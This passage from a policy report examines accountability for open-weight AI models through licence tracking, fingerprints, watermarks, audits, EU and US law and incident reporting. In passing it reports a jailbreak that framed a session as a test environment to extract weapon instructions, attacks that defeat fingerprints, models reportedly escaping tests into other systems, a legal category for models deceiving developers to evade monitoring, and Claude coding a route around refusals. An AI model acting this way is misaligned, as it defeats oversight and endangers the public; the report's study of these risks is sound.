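Much of the loss looks like neglect, because developers often fail to meet even the light conditions of permissive licences such as MIT. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of permissively labelled models lacked the full licence text. Of the applications built on models that had both the text and a proper copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Keeping a notice is free and restricts no one, so few developers could have had a reason to remove it.

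The way people upload models makes it easy to neglect licensing. Hugging Face asks for a licence label, whereas GitHub projects conventionally include a licence file. In the same audit, 91.9% of the permissively licensed applications had the full licence text. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description is about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives' descriptions include a note that software generated them.

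Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that 15% had different licences. That figure includes parents with permissive licences, which had no restriction to lose, but the changes were mostly from restrictive licences to looser ones. When Gemma's licence was replaced, the new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Merging may add to this shift. Xu and colleagues found that 6.6% of merges between restricted and unrestricted models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted.

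Restrictions last longer in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues examined PyPI, a public library of Python packages, and scored licences from 0 for permissive to 1 for strong copyleft. Among packages that depended directly on packages scoring 1, the average score was 0.53. It fell to 0.42 one step later, then levelled off for the next three steps. Each package lists its dependencies in a machine-readable form, so the connection stays visible. The comparison is loose because the scores measure how strict the licences are, not whether anyone can audit them.

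None of these studies measures harmful use. A fraudster can use a model whose label is intact, and a hospital can comply with the original licence while using a copy that has lost its label. The studies also can't show how much a visible restriction changes what people do, which is what matters if licences are to replace a control set before release.

### Making platforms fill the gaps

A platform could stop relying on uploaders to repeat the terms. Xu and colleagues simulated several rules for models with no recognisable licence. Under an inheritance rule, such a model takes the strictest licence among its ancestors. Under mandatory declaration, the platform treats every model it acts on as restricted unless the model can inherit a status. The table shows the average distance at which the auditable proportion falls to 20%.

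| Share of unlicensed models the platform acts on | Inheritance | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Having unlicensed models inherit a licence from an ancestor achieves almost nothing until the platform applies the rule to most of them. Some have no ancestor with a clear licence, and each missing licence makes the models derived from that model harder to audit. Mandatory declaration of a licence fills those gaps. But when the platform acted on 75% of the unlicensed models, results for both rules varied widely depending on which models it happened to reach.

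Part of the improvement from mandatory declaration is artificial, because a default of "restricted" records a restriction even when no developer of the model or its ancestors chose one. The simulation also assumes that the declarations are true, but the anonymous uploader in case C, who strips a model's safeguards, could claim to have trained the model from scratch and choose the MIT licence.

Software can also guess missing metadata. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, used the configuration file that tells other programs how to load a model. Developers add and remove settings in this file when they modify a model, so it contains clues about what they did. By combining the settings with the model's tags, the team filled in missing entries for 167,089 models and raised the number of traceable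 licence histories from 60,965 to 131,356. The share with incompatible licences rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%.

Predicting a model's licence is useful for finding models that deserve a closer look. But the prediction is only a guess about what the uploader would have chosen, and it can't give anyone permission or take it away. An uploader who wants to cause a wrong prediction can change the tags and probably many of the settings.

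Better lineage records would help most with honest mistakes. The start-up in case B, which weakened a model's safeguards by accident, has no reason to hide which model it started from. If someone discovers the weakness, the platform could use the records to warn everyone who built on the start-up's version. Records could also help the hospital in case A (wrong drug doses) learn of a fault in the original weights. Neither benefit depends on whether a court would enforce the licence.

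### Recognising a model by its fingerprint

A platform that can't trust the uploader has to examine the model itself. For example, the developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives the same reply to that prompt, it probably came from the original.

Some planted fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning. *DNF* (2026) fine-tuned marked models on two common instruction datasets, after which one scheme failed every time and another still worked 100% of the time. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand. Nasery, Contente and colleagues completely bypassed ten recently proposed schemes while keeping the models useful (*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025).

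Other fingerprints use patterns that a model already has. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal pattern associated with refusing a request. This pattern survives fine-tuning, compression and merging, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. The fingerprint is therefore badly suited to case C, where the uploader breaks that training.

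*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more promising method, called TrFP. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which changes the model's internal representation of the text. TrFP gives the original model and the suspect model the same 200 test inputs. For each layer, it records how much the representation changes, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the representation has moved from its starting point. It then compares the two records, and a similarity score of at least 0.5 counts as a match. The method needs the suspect model's weights, which a platform has.

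Tang and colleagues tested six methods on models from seven families, using the same cut-off for all of them.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Weights | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal representations | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal representations | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Patterns of attention between words | 100% | 71.4% |
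| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

A platform that acted on the false matches would accuse innocent developers. Models trained separately on similar data often develop similar representations. A higher cut-off would help some of the older methods but would not be enough for REEF. Even after the team corrected a statistical bias in REEF's scores, one small Qwen model looked more like a separately trained model than like its own fine-tuned version.

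The methods that compare weights have the opposite weakness and can miss heavily modified relatives. Llemma, a mathematics model, is a version of Llama 2 with extensive further training. ICS gave the pair a similarity of 0.02, while TrFP gave it more than 0.99.

TrFP also withstood deliberate evasion in a test that fine-tuned two models to look different from their originals. The test assumed that the attacker knew the method but not the owner's test inputs. The score fell sharply on the attacker's own inputs but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's. The owner's inputs therefore have to stay secret, which could be awkward in a dispute, because an owner that revealed them to prove its case could no longer rely on them.

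The test was also fairly small. TrFP made no false matches among 672 unrelated pairs, but even if those pairs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true false-match rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, comparing one original model with two million repositories would produce more than 8,000 false matches. A platform could use a match as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't remove a model on that evidence alone.

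### Watermarks in a model's text

Unlike a fingerprint, a watermark might help someone who has only a suspicious message, because it is a statistical pattern in the model's text. The model uses certain words slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a detector can recognise this over a long enough passage. A host can add the pattern as the model writes, but people who run an open-weight model can switch that step off. Researchers have therefore tried to build the pattern into the weights.

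*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters a model's last layer, which scores the possible next words, so that a detector can recognise the model's text. The detector recognised at least 99% of passages of about 200 tokens while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary text. Compressing the model made almost no difference. After one model was fine-tuned on a common set of instructions, the detector still caught all of its news-style passages but only about 70% of its answers to instructions. The developer has to keep the unmarked weights secret, so this method can't be used on models that are already public.

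Other watermarks have proved more fragile. Detection of *MarkTune* (2025) fell from 96% to 75% after compression and to 58% after merging. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on a subject cut detection on that subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%. They also simulated a merge at every step of a watermark's training, which raised detection after one common kind of merge by an average of 25 percentage points. Durability against merging matters because Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, and most of the people who made them probably weren't trying to remove a watermark.

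In case C, an investigator could test the fraudsters' messages for a watermark without finding their copy of the model. But many scam messages are short, and the uploader may have weakened the watermark while removing the refusals. The fraudsters could also have another model rewrite each message. When Bakshi and colleagues tried this, detection fell to 91% for one marked model and 79% for another. False alarms are also a problem, since a test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag 10,000 out of a million innocent messages.

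### An uploader who won't cooperate

Of these remedies, a fingerprint like TrFP is the most likely to work against the uploader in case C. Hugging Face could compare each new upload with well-known models, recognise the original even if the uploader had lied about it, and restore the missing licence terms to the page. But a match doesn't show who uploaded the model or who downloaded it. The uploader could also share the file somewhere that doesn't check, and the fraudsters would ignore the restored terms. The group in case D, which is planning a deadly attack, uploads nothing, so no platform would have a file to examine.

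Many people who strip safeguards from models don't hide it. Stokel-Walker found thousands of such models openly tagged on Hugging Face. A fingerprint would add little to what the platform can already read on those models' pages, and the outcome depends on whether the platform acts.

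## Audit rights

A fingerprint can connect a model to its source, but it doesn't show how anyone is using the model. Finding that out requires inspecting the systems and records of whoever runs it, and an audit right is a legal or contractual power to do so. "Audit" can also mean an outside safety test before release, which can cause confusion about what audits could replace.

### Three things called an audit

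| | Examination before release | Inspection of a customer | Regulator's inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is inspected | The upstream provider and its model | A customer that received the weights by private transfer | Any company the law covers, usually the provider |
| By whom | Outside experts, usually at the provider's invitation | The provider, or an auditor it hires | Officials, or experts they appoint |
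| Against what standard | Safety tests and risk limits, often the provider's own | The contract | The law |
| With what consequence | The provider may delay or change the release | Repair, damages or the end of the contract | Orders, fines or withdrawal of the product |

An examination before release is itself an ex-ante control, so a proposal to replace such controls with audits can count only inspections of customers and the regulator's powers.

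### What an audit needs

An audit is useful only if the auditor knows whom to inspect, can access the relevant systems, has records worth inspecting, can understand them, and can compel corrections.

All five conditions may hold in case A, where a hospital's model suggests wrong drug doses. The hospital is easy to find, but the upstream provider knows that the hospital uses its model only if it delivered the weights under a contract. A health regulator knows about the hospital but may not know that it uses a model.

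The auditor needs access to the version of the model that staff use and the software around it. Testing only the original weights would miss an error that the hospital introduced by fine-tuning. Access is sensitive because many hospitals run models locally to keep patient records private. An auditor could work on the hospital's premises and see the records with names removed.

Good records would show each dose the model suggested, what the staff did with the suggestion, what happened to the patient and which version of the model was running. If the hospital overwrites the old model at every update, nobody can rerun the version whose suggestion harmed someone. The contract should therefore require the hospital to keep old versions as well as records.

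The audit team needs someone who understands doses and someone who understands models, but it is harder to say who is qualified to audit the models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reported that there were no widely adopted norms for AI audits in January 2024. In June 2026, the European Commission's AI Office was still asking experts how independent and qualified the outside evaluators of the most advanced models should be (*Call for participants*, 2026).

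Finally, someone must be able to make the hospital fix the problem. A provider can threaten to sue or end the contract, and a health regulator may be able to order the hospital to stop using the model. The hospital would probably cooperate with either the provider or the regulator.

In case C, an anonymous uploader strips a model's safeguards and fraudsters use the result. An auditor has nobody to send a demand to, and the other conditions don't help much. Anyone competent can download the file and confirm that it no longer refuses requests, but any records of the fraud are on the fraudsters' computers, and an auditor can't order people it can't identify to stop. The hosting platform is known, so a regulator with the right powers could inspect its account records. That might lead to the uploader, or at least to the removal of the listing, but copies would remain.

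### What factory audits miss

Clothing brands have audited their suppliers' factories for decades, so there is good evidence about how such audits go wrong. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of them. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when the same auditor had visited the factory before, and when the audit team had less training or experience. The study couldn't observe violations that auditors left out, but it seems unlikely that factories actually had fewer violations whenever the supplier paid.

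*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides stronger evidence about payment, from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also polluted less.

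Even an auditor who wants to find problems may miss them. In August 2012 an auditing firm certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under a well-known labour standard. The next month a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Two months later a fire killed more than 100 workers at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh. Walmart said a supplier had subcontracted work there without Walmart's permission.

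A model is even easier to pass on than a sewing order. A customer could give the weights to a contractor and show the auditor only its own well-run servers. It could also fine-tune the model again the week after the audit. The start-up in case B, which accidentally weakens a model's safeguards, could do this without meaning to evade the audit.

Providers of AI models may also be less eager to audit than clothing brands or software companies. A software company that inspects a business customer may find unlicensed copies and collect the unpaid fees. An AI provider that finds a customer has skipped its safety tests collects nothing and ends up in a dispute with the customer. It might prefer not to know if knowing would make it partly responsible. A contract can partly address these problems by naming an independent auditor, setting a fixed fee and requiring the provider to pay it.

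### One per cent of the customers

Suppose a provider has delivered a model to 2,000 customers and can afford to audit 20 of them (1%) each year, chosen at random. Any one customer has about a 95% chance of going five years without an audit. If 100 customers are breaking their promises, the provider will audit one of them a year on average, and has about a 36% chance of auditing none in any given year.

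Such a small chance of inspection also does little to deter violations. If a customer saves $50,000 a year by skipping safety tests, and only an audit would reveal this, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to make skipping them unprofitable. A court might refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that large.

The provider can make better use of its audits by choosing which customers to visit. If 100 of the customers use the model where an error could kill someone, 20 audits a year would reach each of them once every five years. The provider could also require every customer to send in test results and use audits to check some of them for accuracy. It could carry out an extra inspection when someone reports a fault.

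A provider can audit only its customers. If it audits 20 of its 2,000 customers each year, and the weights leak to 18,000 other people who run copies, those audits reach 0.1% of all users. Even auditing every customer would reach none of the people running leaked copies. The provider also couldn't assume that these people behave like its customers, since people planning fraud don't usually sign contracts that allow inspections.

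### What an auditor can learn from the weights

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in an influential paper that auditors need more than the ability to question a model. Outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access, which let them send requests and read the answers. White-box access gives an auditor the weights, a view of the model's internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune it.

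An auditor who has the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, and use this to search for a prompt that produces one. The result often looks like gibberish, so a person trying ordinary sentences would be very unlikely to find it. An auditor without the weights can develop an attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 started as attacks on open models.

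Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's refusals hide, as it did when OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

An auditor can also look for evidence that a problem is absent, which is very hard to get from questions alone. The paper's example is a model that might flatter users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Questioning the model can reveal this behavior, but a clean result could just mean that the auditor asked the wrong questions. The auditor could also train a classifier on the model's internal activity. If the classifier can't distinguish users who said they were conservative from users who said they were liberal, that is better evidence that the model won't treat them differently, though not proof, because methods for interpreting models are still imperfect.

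A provider can allow such tests without handing over a copy of the weights. Auditors can run the tests remotely on the provider's servers or in a secure room on its premises. International nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors handle secrets under strict confidentiality rules.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of questioning. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, though not always enough, and points out that such access carries less risk and tests how the system would behave in use. This is largely right for case A, where an auditor can compare the model's doses with a pharmacist's without seeing the weights. White-box access matters more when the concern is what a hostile expert could get out of the model.

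Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released its evaluation 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, with mixed results on safeguards and security. CAISI did not need a right to inspect Z.ai to test the model, because the weights were public.

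But outsiders can't test everything. Casper and colleagues note in their work on open technical problems that open-weight models are hard to test at scale because they differ in design and new ones keep arriving. Tests that involve tampering are especially expensive because someone has to fine-tune each model.

Providers could do more of this work themselves. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluations suit closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose a set of "proportional evaluation" approaches. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one satisfied the first four approaches, and most satisfied none. Outsiders can run some of the missing tests after a release, when a bad result can no longer prevent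 it.

Public weights also leave out much of what an auditor would like to know. They don't come with the provider's internal test results, and often not with the training data, which could help trace a fault to its origin. An auditor can't learn about private deployments from the weights either. Studying every layer of GLM-5.2 wouldn't show which hospitals use it, how they have modified it or what doses it suggests to their staff.

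### The EU's inspection powers

The European Union has given a regulator some power to get information that providers don't publish. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets duties for providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks). The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when that information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can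 appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer binding. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine, including for failing to answer requests properly, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies only to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

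These powers largely satisfy the five conditions for the company that made a model, but they don't extend to everyone who uses it. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office also oversees some AI systems, mainly those that a model's own provider builds and those inside very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities enforce the rules for others. In case A, the AI Office could question the upstream provider about the original model, but a national authority would normally have to deal with the hospital. In case C, the AI Office could question the original provider, who would know nothing about the uploader.

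The European Commission calls informal talks its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

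Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first asked companies that had not published summaries of their training data to explain how they complied with the transparency and copyright rules. The second covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Providers of open weights can say little about such monitoring.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission*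 (2026).

The Act may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

These investigations concern how companies run their own tests, so they won't show how far the Commission's powers over published weights extend. If the Commission asked a provider to recall an open-weight model, the provider could take down its official page but couldn't delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

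## Incident reporting and monitoring

An auditor who can visit only a few of a model's users depends on other people to report where something has gone wrong. Incident reports require few resources and can come from anyone who sees a problem, including people the upstream provider doesn't know about. Many problems are first found by monitoring a model in use for signs of trouble. A provider can do this directly if it hosts the model, but if it has published the weights, it mostly has to wait for others to report problems.

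### What counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes even one death (such as a patient's from a wrong dose), serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid, a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

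Two American states set a much higher bar. The current text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
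3. People lose control of a frontier model, and this causes a death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents the same way.

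Case D, in which a group uses a model to kill a great many people, fits this definition if the weapon was biological and the model gave expert-level help. It may not fit if the group carried out a cyberattack and directed the model closely throughout. The wrong drug doses in case A wouldn't qualify however many patients died, because the model only made suggestions to staff. The fraud in case C wouldn't qualify either, because people choose the victims and send the messages. The start-up in case B has weakened a model's safeguards but hasn't yet hurt anyone.

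### Who has to report, and how soon

The table compares the main reporting duties as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that have signed it | A serious incident involving their model | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
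| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or widespread harm, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Waiting for the high-risk rules, which the EU agreed to postpone |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
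| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 55 covers models, and the Code of Practice replaces its vague deadline with a specific number of days. Tse and colleagues note that the Code's reporting duty extends to openly licensed models with systemic risk. Article 73 covers finished systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, Article 73 may add little in case A, because dosing errors fall under the EU's older rules for reporting device faults if the hospital's software counts as a medical device.

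Of the two American laws, only California's is in force. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its start date, and Counsel Stack publishes the reporting section. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still showed the January 2027 start date in late October. New York's 72-hour reporting period can begin before a developer is sure what happened, because facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred are enough to start it.

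Most people who handle a released model have no duty under either state law. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models fall outside New York's Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act therefore doesn't cover the hospital, the start-up or Hugging Face. They and any member of the public may report voluntarily, but both states require officials to review only developers' reports. Reviewing the others is optional.

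Publishing weights counts as deployment in New York, so the reporting duty applies to open-weight providers too. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. A smaller company that publishes a frontier model must also report, but this penalty clause does not cover it.

The bigger difficulty is that these deadlines start when the provider learns of an incident, so a provider that never hears about one involving its open-weight model never misses a deadline. New York's governor anticipated part of this problem when signing the original Act in December 2025. In a memo reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor wrote that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated party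 had modified the model. The reporting section that lawmakers passed in 2026 omits this allowance, though it lets developers amend a report later.

The EU's Code goes a little further. It asks providers to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, and to make it easy for downstream developers and users to report problems. An open-weight provider can do both, but it still depends on the people who see the harm knowing whose model they were using.

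### Regulators, providers and the public

A regulator can compare reports from several companies and may be able to order someone to act. The upstream provider can check whether a fault was in the original weights. A public report can reach people running copies of the model whom neither the regulator nor the provider could identify.

Under the laws in the table, reports go to regulators, and in the American states very little of the information reaches anyone else. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will instead produce an anonymised summary each year. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists California's first summary as due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

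Companies may report incidents more candidly if their reports stay confidential, and publishing a detailed account of a successful attack could help other attackers. But an annual summary without names won't help a company decide whether to switch off a model now, and neither state's reporting section requires anyone to warn the people running that model.

Outsiders who report problems to an upstream provider depend on its goodwill. In September 2026 the security firm Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, one of Moonshot's open-weight models, by presenting the session as a secure test environment. The model then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News published its account. Even if Moonshot had fixed the problem quickly, people with their own copies would have received the fix only if they chose to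 update.

### From harm to correction

A report leads to a correction only if all of these things happen:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone realises that AI contributed to it.
3. Someone works out which model it was.
4. The information reaches a person who has a duty, or at least a reason, to report it.
5. That person files a report.
6. Whoever receives the report does something that works.

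Much of the evidence on where monitoring goes wrong comes from practitioners. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines 87 papers with the views of more than 250 participants in three workshops that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. It shows problems at every step, but because it is a catalogue of complaints, it can't show how often each one occurs.

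Harm is hard to notice when it is small for each victim. One paper in the review raises the problem of how to record a harm that affects thousands of people but can't be observed in any one of them. Some of the fraud in case C might be like this, because a bank that sees slightly more scam payments each month can't tell which of them a model contributed to.

A person who notices the harm may see only a message or an app, not the model behind it. Fingerprints and lineage records can help connect an app's model to its source, but only after somebody suspects the model. The upstream provider usually doesn't know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors this and passes on what it finds. The deployer may be unable to share its logs because they contain personal data or because it has promised its customers confidentiality.

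Workshop participants complained that companies gain little by reporting incidents and may lose by it. Some didn't know where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and researchers in the review noted that no central body receives such reports. Others said it was unclear how to respond when monitoring found something unusual.

An incident has to get through every step, so moderate losses at each one lead to a large loss overall. The figures below are invented and combine some of the steps.

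| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 50% | 500 |
| Someone links it to AI and to the right model | 40% | 200 |
| Someone files a report | 50% | 100 |
| The recipient takes effective action | 50% | 50 |

Only 5% of the incidents lead to a correction, although no single stage looks especially weak. A reporting law mainly affects the third stage, reporting. If it got people to report every incident they had linked to a model, the share would double to 10%. If every report also led to effective action, it would reach 20%. The other 80% would still go uncorrected because nobody had noticed them or linked them to a model.

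The real percentages are unknown, and public databases of AI incidents can't supply them, because each has its own criteria for inclusion and much of what they record depends on news coverage. California's first summary should begin to provide better data on reports, but a count of reports can't show how many incidents went unreported.

### What a host can see

A host can carry out most of these steps itself. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The researchers wanted to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system, and then engineer them into the virus. Such work can contribute to vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application said the research would take place at a military research institute.

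Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's investigation, which found that the request was connected to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide where it came from. Before the end of the month, Anthropic had banned the accounts and told government authorities and other affected AI companies. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

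Anthropic noticed, linked and reported the activity in less than a month because it could see the request, knew which model had received it and could look at related accounts. Acting effectively was harder, since the platform's operator used new identities to regain access within days. The operator then changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

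Other cases from the same period show more gaps. Some of the platform's traffic went through a service that didn't retain the content of requests. Two other projects, on venoms and toxins, proceeded largely without interference because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and the people running these projects were experts studying new compounds. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So even a host that can read the conversations may struggle to tell which ones are incidents.

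Monitoring can at least lead to action on a large scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That figure covers violations of every kind, and one person can open many accounts, so it is a poor measure of how much harm occurred.

If the chikungunya platform had run an open-weight model on its own computers from the start, there would have been no blocked request to investigate. One participant told Rao and colleagues that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another of Anthropic's cases partly illustrates the monitoring problem. A researcher linked to the Chinese military was using Claude to develop software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and had connected the software to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the accounts it found but could do nothing about the second model, and the company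 that made that model may not know what the researcher was using it for.

Open-weight providers have some indirect signals of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest that they study how people abuse comparable hosted models, watch the derivatives others publish, and share warnings with other companies. Anthropic's report is useful here because a company about to publish a model can test whether the model would help with the kinds of work Anthropic found. Such a test can reveal a type of misuse, but it won't identify anyone who is doing it.

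### What a report can change after release

In aviation, a report can stop a dangerous product from being used anywhere. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days of the second crash. They could do this because every airliner is on a register and needs official permission to fly. Drug regulators can similarly tell pharmacies to stop dispensing a drug and manufacturers to recall it. Any tablets patients still have at home will run out.

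Nobody keeps a register of downloaded weights or gives people permission to run them, and copies don't expire. A report about an open-weight model can still lead to warnings, takedowns, better defences and a different decision about the next release.

Warnings work best when the people running the model want to avoid the harm, as the hospital in case A does. A good warning would include a test for the fault as well as the model's name, so that a hospital that doesn't know which model its software vendor used could still check. For example, if the fault makes the model double the dose for patients with weak kidneys, the regulator could circulate ten sample prescriptions that expose it.

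The UK AI Security Institute points out that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, even though nobody can reverse the release. It also suggests that developers replace a harmful model with a safer one so that the old version becomes obsolete sooner. Most ordinary users will probably switch if the replacement is better, but people who value the old model for the ability the developer removed won't.

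Governments and companies can also use reports to decide which defences to work on first. *Recommendations*, published in 2024 by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists options that include restricting physical materials when a model helps people make dangerous objects, and improving the filters that catch targeted scam emails. In case C, banks and email providers that learn how the new messages are written can block some of them without discovering which model the fraudsters used.

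Reports may matter most for the next release. NTIA argued that restrictions on open weights are most effective before an ability appears in any open-weight model, because the ability may be impossible to remove afterwards. It proposed monitoring the leading closed models for advance notice of new abilities, and called the time until open models catch up the "policymaking runway". At the time, it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later, and it wanted the government to collect more.

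Reports from hosts are some of the evidence NTIA had in mind. If hosts discover in March that their newest models give real help with dangerous work on viruses, and open models are six months behind, other developers have until about September to filter their training data, test more thoroughly or decide against publishing. The report then prevents harm by helping developers improve the controls they set before release, so it can't replace those controls.

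### Whether partial reporting is enough

Supporters of incident reporting can fairly object that the 5% in the example makes reporting look less effective than it is. One report may lead to a correction that prevents hundreds of similar incidents, so regulators need to hear about each kind of harm, not every incident. People also have many chances to report a harm that happens often.

In the invented example, each incident has a 10% chance of leading to a report. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one report after n incidents is

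**1 − 0.9^n**

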